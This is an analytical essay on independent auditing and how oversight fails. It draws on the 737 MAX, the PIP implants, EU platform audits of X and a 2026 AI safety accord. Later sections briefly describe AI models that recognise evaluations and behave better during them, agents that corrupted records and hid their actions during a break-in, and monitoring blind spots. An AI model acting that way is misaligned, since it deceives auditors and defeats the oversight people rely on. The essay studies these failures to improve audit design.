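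The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor fed false data to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals didn't mention the software.

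Several official inquiries asked why the FAA had not stopped this. A House committee said in interim findings, quoted by Good Morning America in March 2020, that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system and had played down its novelty "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training. This mattered because the FAA gave more attention to new and dangerous features but relied heavily on Boeing to identify them.

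During development, Boeing also changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far as in the original design. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot-training requirements said they did not.

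Other information stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked.

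Delegation was only part of the problem. The committee's final report, written by the staff of its Democratic majority, blames the FAA as well as Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's phrase "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Employing more of them would not have solved that problem. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told a House hearing that the certification system was not broken, though he accepted that it could improve.

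The 737 MAX had passed certification. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complaining that both Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant: "it was compliant and people died". Even in aviation, which has far more detailed rules than AI, an aircraft could pass a compliance audit without being safe, which is what an adequacy assessment would test.

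Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, enacted in December 2020 and still in force. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. Those that knowingly hide such information face fines.
- The FAA approves each new delegate individually. Previously Boeing could appoint them itself under the FAA's general authorisation.
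- Each delegate has an FAA adviser to talk to, and a manager who interferes with a delegate's work can face a fine.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

These reforms are sensible, and two would be easy to copy for AI. A government could require developers to disclose any change that makes a model more dangerous than the version the auditor examined, and it could give auditors a named official to contact. But Boeing still pays the delegates, and the disclosure rule still relies on the company to recognise and admit what is critical. The reporting line failed at Boeing because information about MCAS had to pass through a company with a strong commercial reason to keep the regulator's attention elsewhere.

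### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

An outside certifier, by contrast, may never learn what insiders know. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. EU law at the time required makers of such devices to hire a notified body, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. TÜV's job was to audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing implants, buying materials and controlling production. It didn't routinely test the implants themselves.

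The implant maker PIP used cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone, the law firm Bristows recounts. Its auditor, TÜV, inspected the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of buying it before the visits. Surgeons later reported that unusually many implants were rupturing, which gave French health inspectors a reason to suspect PIP that TÜV apparently lacked. The inspectors uncovered the fraud when they visited in March 2010.

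Anyone with PIP's full invoices and sales figures could have detected its fraud without a tip. The company bought too little medical silicone to fill the many thousands of implants it sold, so it must have been filling some with something else. An AI auditor could make a similar check by comparing a developer's computing bills with the training runs it has declared.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the certifier should have read PIP's business records, visited unannounced and tested the product. PIP was insolvent by then, so TÜV was the only company left to sue. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's top court what the law required of a notified body.

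In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. According to the court's summary, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

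This duty is weaker than it sounds, because a certifier can reduce its obligations by checking less. If it never opens the invoices, it is unlikely to find evidence that something is wrong with them. A careful certifier might even face more liability than a lazy one, because it would find more warning signs that it had to follow up.

The ruling was better for patients on the question of whom a certifier owes a duty to. Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, notes that the court saw the purpose of a notified body's work as protecting the device's end users. But the court left each country to decide when those users could sue, and national courts had already disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had considered the question had found for TÜV, according to National Law Review's *Liability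 Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017, but in 2020 the country's highest civil court accepted that a patient could in principle sue a notified body for negligence. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV had been negligent. That ruling came more than ten years after the fraud came to light, too late to be much help to women who had needed money for an operation in 2010.

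An American victim of an AI catastrophe would probably do worse under the proposed FRONTIER Act. The July text would make IVOs immune from suits over carelessness, and a certifier fooled by its client is at most careless.

The EU also changed what notified bodies must do. When TÜV audited PIP's procedures, the company knew the dates in advance, and no rule required TÜV to compare the paperwork with what was in the implants. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples or watch the manufacturer test them. One surprise visit in five years is not many, but manufacturers no longer know when they would need to hide materials, as PIP hid its drums.

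### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

TÜV Rheinland found too little, but the EU's Digital Services Act shows what can happen when an auditor finds more than its client would like. The Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must undergo an independent audit every year at its own expense, and the auditor must rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The platform picks the auditor. The European Commission doesn't license these firms, but it can itself investigate and fine platforms.

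Auditors examined 19 services in the first round in 2024. KPMG, Deloitte and EY did 17 of the audits, and many of these firms had existing relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion (Gjorgjiev, 2026). The audits cover dozens of duties and one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so these results are less severe than they may sound.

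The auditors were much more lenient about the duty that most resembles AI safety work, assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. For example, a platform must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. Three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments, but avoided saying whether their client should already have done one for a particular feature.

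The law sets no benchmarks for these duties, so the platforms largely set their own. The accounting firm BDO's 2025 audit report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. A frontier developer that writes the framework for its own audit is in much the same position.

### What the platforms' reports leave out

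EU law already requires a platform to publish its audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may remove confidential information and anything that would endanger security or harm users, but it must then send regulators the complete report with its reasons for each removal. This is much stricter than the enacted Illinois rule on AI audits.

The consulting firm FTI wrote X's *Independent Audit* (2024), the first audit of the platform. The public version redacts the names of the audit staff, which does little harm. It also omits the documents meant to prove that FTI was qualified for the job. FTI itself withheld these because anyone could read them if they were published, but offered them to interested parties who asked in writing.

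The gaps in FTI's evidence matter more than the redactions. FTI notes that it had less evidence in some areas because of information that X regarded as commercially or legally privileged, but its summary doesn't name the areas. FTI also left out any duty for which it had too little evidence to judge. The Commission has a right to the complete report, but that doesn't fill these gaps.

The Commission itself refused even to consider releasing X's 2023 risk assessment to a journalist who requested it. It cited X's commercial interests, its own investigation and the audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and release as much as possible.

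### One duty, two opinions

The Act requires large platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. People must be able to search it by several criteria at once, and software must be able to query it through a programming interface. In August 2024 FTI rated X "positive with comments" on making the archive available and "positive" on its contents.

In December 2025 the European Commission found that X had broken the same article of the Act. The Commission had marked its decision, *Commission Decision* (2025), for restricted circulation, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy to the public in January 2026. X had cited the favourable audit in its defence. The Commission replied that audits inform its supervision but that it need not accept their results "at face-value".

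The auditor and the Commission saw much the same facts about X's search tool, which let users search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. FTI recommended that X allow searches across several countries but still found that X complied, while the Commission treated the limit as a breach. FTI also got an error message when it tried to use the programming interface, and the Commission quoted that message as evidence against X. The details in FTI's report were therefore more useful than its conclusion, "positive with comments", and an official who saw only the conclusion would have missed them.

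FTI and the Commission also disagreed about facts. FTI concluded that the archive included the content of advertisements. The Commission found that it gave users a link instead, which stopped being useful if the advertiser deleted the post. The Commission also relied on a French researcher's study of advertisements that X had shown to 151 users. Only 58% of a random sample of 250 were in the archive. X made users wait 200 seconds for a search report, supposedly for technical reasons, but when Commission officials bypassed the delay in their own tests, they got accurate reports in 15 seconds.

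The law is new, and its search requirement is vague enough that honest readers could disagree about it, so the Commission's reading doesn't prove that FTI was careless. FTI's favourable conclusion about an interface that didn't work when FTI tried it is harder to defend. X blamed a bug, which it said it fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission sent X its preliminary findings and six weeks before FTI finished its audit.

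The auditor and the Commission did agree that X had broken the ban on deceptive design, but apparently for different reasons. In its summary, FTI criticises X for having no proper process to find manipulative features. The Commission objected to a particular feature, the blue "verified" tick that X sold to users without meaningfully verifying who they were. An auditor that checks processes can reach the right conclusion without noticing the feature that misleads people.

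| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, 2025 | European Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design | Negative | No opinion | Breach |
| Searchable advertising archive | Positive with comments | No opinion | Breach |
| Content of the archive | Positive | No opinion | Breach |
| Assessing what drives systemic risks | Negative | No opinion | Still investigating |
| Reducing systemic risks | Negative | No opinion | Still investigating |

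The Commission fined X €120 million for these breaches and for obstructing researchers' access to data.

### How X changed auditors

FTI was the only auditor in the first round of DSA audits to give any platform a negative mark on systemic risks. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from a research group at the University of Amsterdam, cites FTI's audit of X as an example of how to do better. FTI found that X had never properly assessed the risks of its recommendation systems and couldn't produce an assessment it claimed to have made.

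X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might read the law differently. It hired BDO for the next audit. According to Albert, only two of the 19 services changed auditors between the rounds, and X was one of them.

BDO gave no opinion on ten duties, all of which the Commission was investigating. BDO said it couldn't design adequate tests because the Commission might hold evidence that BDO hadn't seen. This was the policy of an industry group to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG all belong. In the first round of audits, auditors had similarly declined to give opinions on systemic risks at four other platforms. Albert suspects that the firms' real worry is liability if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO states in its report that it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X unless it has agreed to in writing.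 The PIP victims spent years in court over whether an auditor is responsible to people other than its client.

X may have had ordinary reasons for the change, and some other European rules require companies to rotate auditors. But X could have predicted the result. BDO's overall opinion was still "negative", like FTI's the year before, so a reader who compared only the overall opinions would see no difference. FTI's was negative because it had found failures, whereas BDO wrote that its own would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten missing duties.

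An auditor can test whether a search tool works without reading the Commission's files, as FTI did during the same investigation. There is a reasonable argument for the policy of silence, since an auditor shouldn't pretend to know what is in those files. But if auditors stop examining a duty whenever a regulator starts investigating it, the regulator gets no help from them on the duties it is most worried about.

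Letting the platform choose its auditor failed here, because X could replace a critical firm with one whose policy was to say nothing. The Commission's power to run its own tests worked, allowing it to establish a breach on a point that one auditor had passed and the next had declined to examine.

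## Whether layers of checking add up when the developer pays and controls access

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026 relies on several layers of checking. An internal team may catch a problem that a company's own safeguards miss, and an outside auditor may catch one that both miss. Such *layered assurance* works well when each check fails for its own reasons, but one fault can defeat several checks at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. In 2011, for example, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant and disabled all but one of its more than a dozen backup diesel generators.

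### What the companies promised

The accord is one page long. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Microsoft and Amazon did not. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each signatory promises:

- controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems
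- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes what they found

The accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review points out. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. The companies plan to meet regularly and write common standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

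The auditor assesses whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Because this is a compliance audit rather than an adequacy assessment, a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as planned.

On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement. The dates are targets under a still nonbinding agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor's report of the meeting.

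| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet |

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. They may therefore agree on the scope and fee before either knows what the job involves. The auditor might also spend January helping to write the standards, and would then be auditing its own advice.

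The accord also doesn't specify how much auditing is enough. Anthropic could presumably point to the six METR employees who already work inside the company. Another signatory could hire a firm for two weeks and meet the same deadline.

A public body exists that could review all this. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. Another member, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The 120-day clock started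 on 15 October, so it ends on about 12 February 2027. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

The working group could ask to read the auditors' reports, but the accord gives it no right to them. Officials may learn more from a separate voluntary scheme. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered officials to set up a way for the government to examine frontier models before release. An official who tests a model directly doesn't need the company's reports about it, though the developer can decline to take part.

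### How much three layers catch

Only three of the accord's four layers look for problems. The fourth, the board committee, reads what the internal team and the auditor write, so it can't catch a problem that both of them missed. Its job is to make the company act on what they found, which is valuable because a vice-president who wants to launch on time would find it harder to overrule a committee of directors than a safety team.

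Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss a serious problem 30% of the time. The rates here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the three fail independently, the chance that they all miss the same problem is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that in 15% of cases the decisive evidence reaches none of them. For example, engineers might have run a model on servers that the monitoring software doesn't cover. All three layers miss every one of those problems. In the remaining 85% of cases they jointly miss 2.7%, as before, so the overall miss rate is

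0.15 + 0.85 × 0.027 ≈ 0.17.

That is about 17%, more than six times the rate for independent layers. Adding more layers that rely on the same evidence barely helps:

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if 15% of problems leave no evidence for any layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 15.0% |

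A fourth layer lowers the miss rate by less than two percentage points, and no number of layers can get it below 15%. Even large improvements to the existing layers don't help much. If each missed only 10% of the problems it had evidence for, the joint miss rate would still be 15.1%. But reducing the hidden cases from 15% to 5% would lower the joint miss rate of the original three layers to 7.6%.

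The example makes each layer worse than before, since a single layer now misses 40.5% of problems instead of 30%. Even if the 30% already includes the hidden cases, the joint miss rate for three layers falls only to 15.5%.

The table also shows that going from one layer to three cuts the miss rate by more than half, even with the hidden cases included. A second reader has a good chance of noticing a test that staff ran a week late or a policy that nobody followed, if the records exist and the reader gets them.

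A company could easily overlook the hidden cases when it estimates how well its layers work. It would naturally count how many past problems each layer caught, but it can count only problems that somebody eventually found. It might then honestly report that each of three layers catches 70% of problems, and multiply the three miss rates to announce a joint miss rate of 2.7%. Testing auditors with planted weaknesses would have the same flaw if officials planted all of them in material the auditor was certain to see.

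### What can blind every layer at once

The most obvious reason several layers of checking could miss the same problem is that the developer selects the evidence. Under the accord, the company's controls produce many of the records that the internal team and the auditor will examine, so a gap in the monitoring would affect both reviews. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in began with transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. If that search missed an agent, neither the company nor the investigators would have seen it.

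Financial auditors have to worry about dishonest managers. Auditors of AI systems also have to worry that the system under investigation might corrupt the records, as some of the agents in that break-in did.

But developers have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that people who could only query a model have worked out some of its hidden characteristics, extracted its training data, trained cheaper models on its answers and found ways around its safeguards. An auditor with deeper access could do more damage, and so could a thief who stole the material from the auditor.

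Checks can also fail together when a model recognises a test and behaves unusually well during it. Researchers call such models "eval-aware". An internal team and an auditor who use similar test setups will then both be falsely reassured. Changing who pays the auditor wouldn't help, since an honest auditor would get the same result.

Access to a model's internals may help an auditor by making its evidence less dependent on the model's behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the auditor can interpret what it sees. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite research in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that didn't. In their own experiment, more access to the internals did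 not always help a detector catch kinds of lies it had not encountered in training, although more computing power did.

Layers can also fail together even when each has all the evidence, because some problems are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of all problems are easy and each layer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer misses 50%. Each layer misses 30% of problems on average, but all three layers miss about 6.3%, more than double the 2.7% given by multiplying the three average miss rates together.

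Shared tests make this worse. If the auditor uses the same questions as the internal team, both will struggle to find a weakness that those questions don't cover. Goyal and colleagues cite a benchmark on which existing lie detectors systematically failed on some types of lie, especially those that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. Two auditors who used the same detector would tend to miss the same lies.

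The signatories' plan to write common standards could therefore help or hurt. Common tests would let readers compare companies and see if one was doing much less than the others. But any gap in the tests would affect six companies at once. A sensible compromise would be a common minimum set of tests, plus others that each auditor designs and doesn't show the company beforehand.

### Who pays the evaluators, and how many there are

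A developer pays its internal team, usually its outside auditor, and generally its directors. If a finding would delay a profitable release, the company that would lose money from the delay also pays everyone who might report the finding or act on it.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. The comparison also applies to layers of checking. Many mortgage bonds had top ratings from two or more agencies, but those ratings failed together because the agencies had made similar assumptions, including that house prices wouldn't fall sharply across the whole country. A second rating therefore added less safety than an investor might have expected.

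Not every evaluator takes the developer's money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million it announced in 2024 through a programme called the Audacious Project. By contrast, the commercial auditing firms that want to enter the field charge fees.

A nonprofit that studies frontier models can refuse developers' fees, but it can do little unless a developer gives it access. Donors can also have opinions about AI, but they can't hide the evidence behind a report they dislike.

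There also aren't many evaluators. The six signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and if each wanted an arrangement the size of Anthropic's with METR, together they would need 36 people with similar skills. Few organisations could cover everything in the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the guidelines call for experts in subjects such as cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety, and for audits that examine the incentives inside the company.

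Evaluators in a small field are more likely to share blind spots. METR and Redwood Research worked together on both of the outside reviews at OpenAI this year, and METR has since hired one of Redwood's researchers. Organisations whose staff read the same papers and work on the same projects will probably think of many of the same tests, though this overlap is normal in a new field and these people may well be the best available. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day also has a reason to soften criticism of it.

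Some auditing firms propose accreditation as the answer. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a model or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent reviews of assessors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing firm, asks for rules.

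Both firms would benefit from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as a note on Desai's article discloses, and Sullivan argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. If the government made accreditation compulsory, firms that already had it would gain customers, while a small research group might not afford the paperwork.

Their interest doesn't make them wrong. Disclosing conflicts is easy, and a firm that helped to design a company's controls shouldn't audit them. Desai also points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records, and neither group is qualified to assess everything. A team with both would probably have fewer blind spots than two teams of the same kind. But accreditation mainly improves the layer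 that the accredited firm belongs to. In the example above, an auditor who missed 10% of visible problems instead of 30% would reduce the joint miss rate from 17.3% to about 15.8%.

### Ways to make the layers more independent

The people who want to fix these problems have proposed several changes, which affect different layers.

| Remedy | What it makes more independent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
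| A public body assigns the auditor | The outside auditor's next contract | Officials must judge competence; new auditors take time to learn |
| Companies pay into a common pool | The outside auditor's income | Roughly $6 million a year or more for six companies; someone must run the pool |
| The auditor reports directly to government | The public reviewer's copy of the findings | Expert staff and secure storage |
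| Protected channels for employees | The evidence available to the auditor and the public reviewer | Time spent on mistaken reports; risk of leaked secrets |
| Logs that the developer can't alter | The evidence available to every layer | Storage, privacy and security; developers still decide what to record |

*Assignment by a public body* would stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one, as X was able to do under the EU's platform law. It was also part of the package that reduced false reports in the Gujarat trial. But Gujarat had many audit firms and hundreds of factories. With only a handful of competent AI evaluators to choose from, officials might find just one who hadn't recently worked for the company.

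Regular reassignment would also waste what an auditor has learned about a company. Officials could assign an auditor for, say, three years and bar the company from ending the contract early.

Giving officials this power also creates a political risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the accord already leaves the executive branch wide latitude to punish developers, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of the danger. An administration that could choose auditors might send a hostile one to a company it disliked. Choosing randomly among qualified auditors would mostly prevent this.

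*Pooled fees* would complement assignment. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit with access to internal records and staff costs $1 million or more, so auditing the six signatories once a year would cost at least $6 million, which these companies could easily afford. But a pool does little if each company still chooses its own auditor, because the auditor still wants to be chosen again. A company could also leave a voluntary pool after a bad report.

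Direct reporting to a government office would stop the developer from softening or delaying the findings before officials read them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require this of licensed assessors, while under the accord the reports go to the company's own board. But officials who read only the report would learn nothing that the auditor didn't already know. A public body adds a layer of checking only if it also gets evidence from elsewhere, by testing the model or talking to staff. Michael's planned warning system would not add one if it carried only what the companies chose to send.

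*Whistleblower channels* address the hidden cases. An engineer who knows about the unmonitored servers can tell an official or the auditor, regardless of what the company put in its files. If such reports revealed the evidence in a third of the hidden cases, the hidden share would fall from 15% to 10%, and the three layers together would miss about 12.4% of problems. Without these reports, a fourth layer that checked the same files would only lower the miss rate to 15.7%.

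Illinois's enacted law will protect safety staff who report violations, but after the dismissals at OpenAI some may still keep quiet. Officials would also need experts to sort real warnings from misunderstandings and grudges. And employees can't report a problem they haven't noticed, such as an agent that has hidden its actions.

Independent logs could help limit the company's control over access. Software would copy records of what models do, who uses them and how much computing power each job takes to a store where neither the company nor its models can change them. The auditor and the public reviewer could then choose what to read, and could compare the records with the company's computing bills.

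This is probably the most useful remedy on the list and the hardest to arrange. The logs would contain customers' private conversations and details of how the company trains its models, so they would attract thieves and need a trustworthy keeper. The companies that rent out data centres are an obvious choice, but some compete with AI developers or own shares in them, and Google runs its own data centres. The developer would also install the recording software, and any machine without it would go unrecorded. An auditor who knows how many chips the company has can at least ask what the unrecorded ones were doing.

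In their open letter, the researchers and evaluators who want full editorial control also propose something simpler. Each company would give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety employees. If the groups designed their own tests and could search for evidence themselves, this would reduce the harm from shared tests and selected evidence. It would not reveal anything that the company's own safety employees couldn't find. Siegel-Singh adds that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would at least make shared mistakes easier to notice.

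### The case for letting developers choose

The Cato Institute thinks the accord is a promising start. It argues that a voluntary commitment can change as fast as the models do, and that companies can choose the auditor they think is best without waiting for a government to license auditors. It also thinks the audit reports could help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

Voluntary access can be arranged faster than audits required by law. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, about a month after its chief executive first proposed the idea, while the compulsory audits in Illinois begin in January 2028. An agreement between two organisations is also easy to revise if it gives the evaluator too little access.

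Compulsory audits can also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will test models for show, to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both concerns seem plausible. A company that wants to find its problems will probably learn more from an evaluator it invited, but a company that doesn't will invite someone undemanding, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind they are dealing with.

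Defenders of the accord also point out that a company that publicly promises safeguards and doesn't provide them might face a lawsuit, because the FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The dates set in December make this more realistic, since it would be much easier to prove that a company hadn't hired an outside auditor by 31 December than that its controls were not "robust". The promise that a board committee "will aim" to meet is much weaker.

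Consumer-protection law might even cover some of the hidden cases. A developer that kept important evidence from its auditor and then advertised the favourable opinion would arguably be deceiving its customers. But the FTC would first have to find out, probably from a whistleblower.

The law has other limits. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks it. A company that truthfully announced that it had hired a weak auditor for a narrow job would not have deceived anyone. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he knows the promises well but might be reluctant to bring a case that made the accord look like a failure.

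The Cato Institute objects that a new developer that never signed the accord would not be bound by its promises, and that smaller companies have had no say in rules that courts may one day treat as the industry standard. The accord also doesn't specify who decides whether controls are robust, what sanctions the government could impose, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action.

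The signatories could answer some of these criticisms without waiting for Congress. By 31 December, each could publish its auditor's name, fee and scope of work, and promise to list everything the auditor asked for and didn't get. Customers could then compare the six companies, and the FTC would have specific statements to check.
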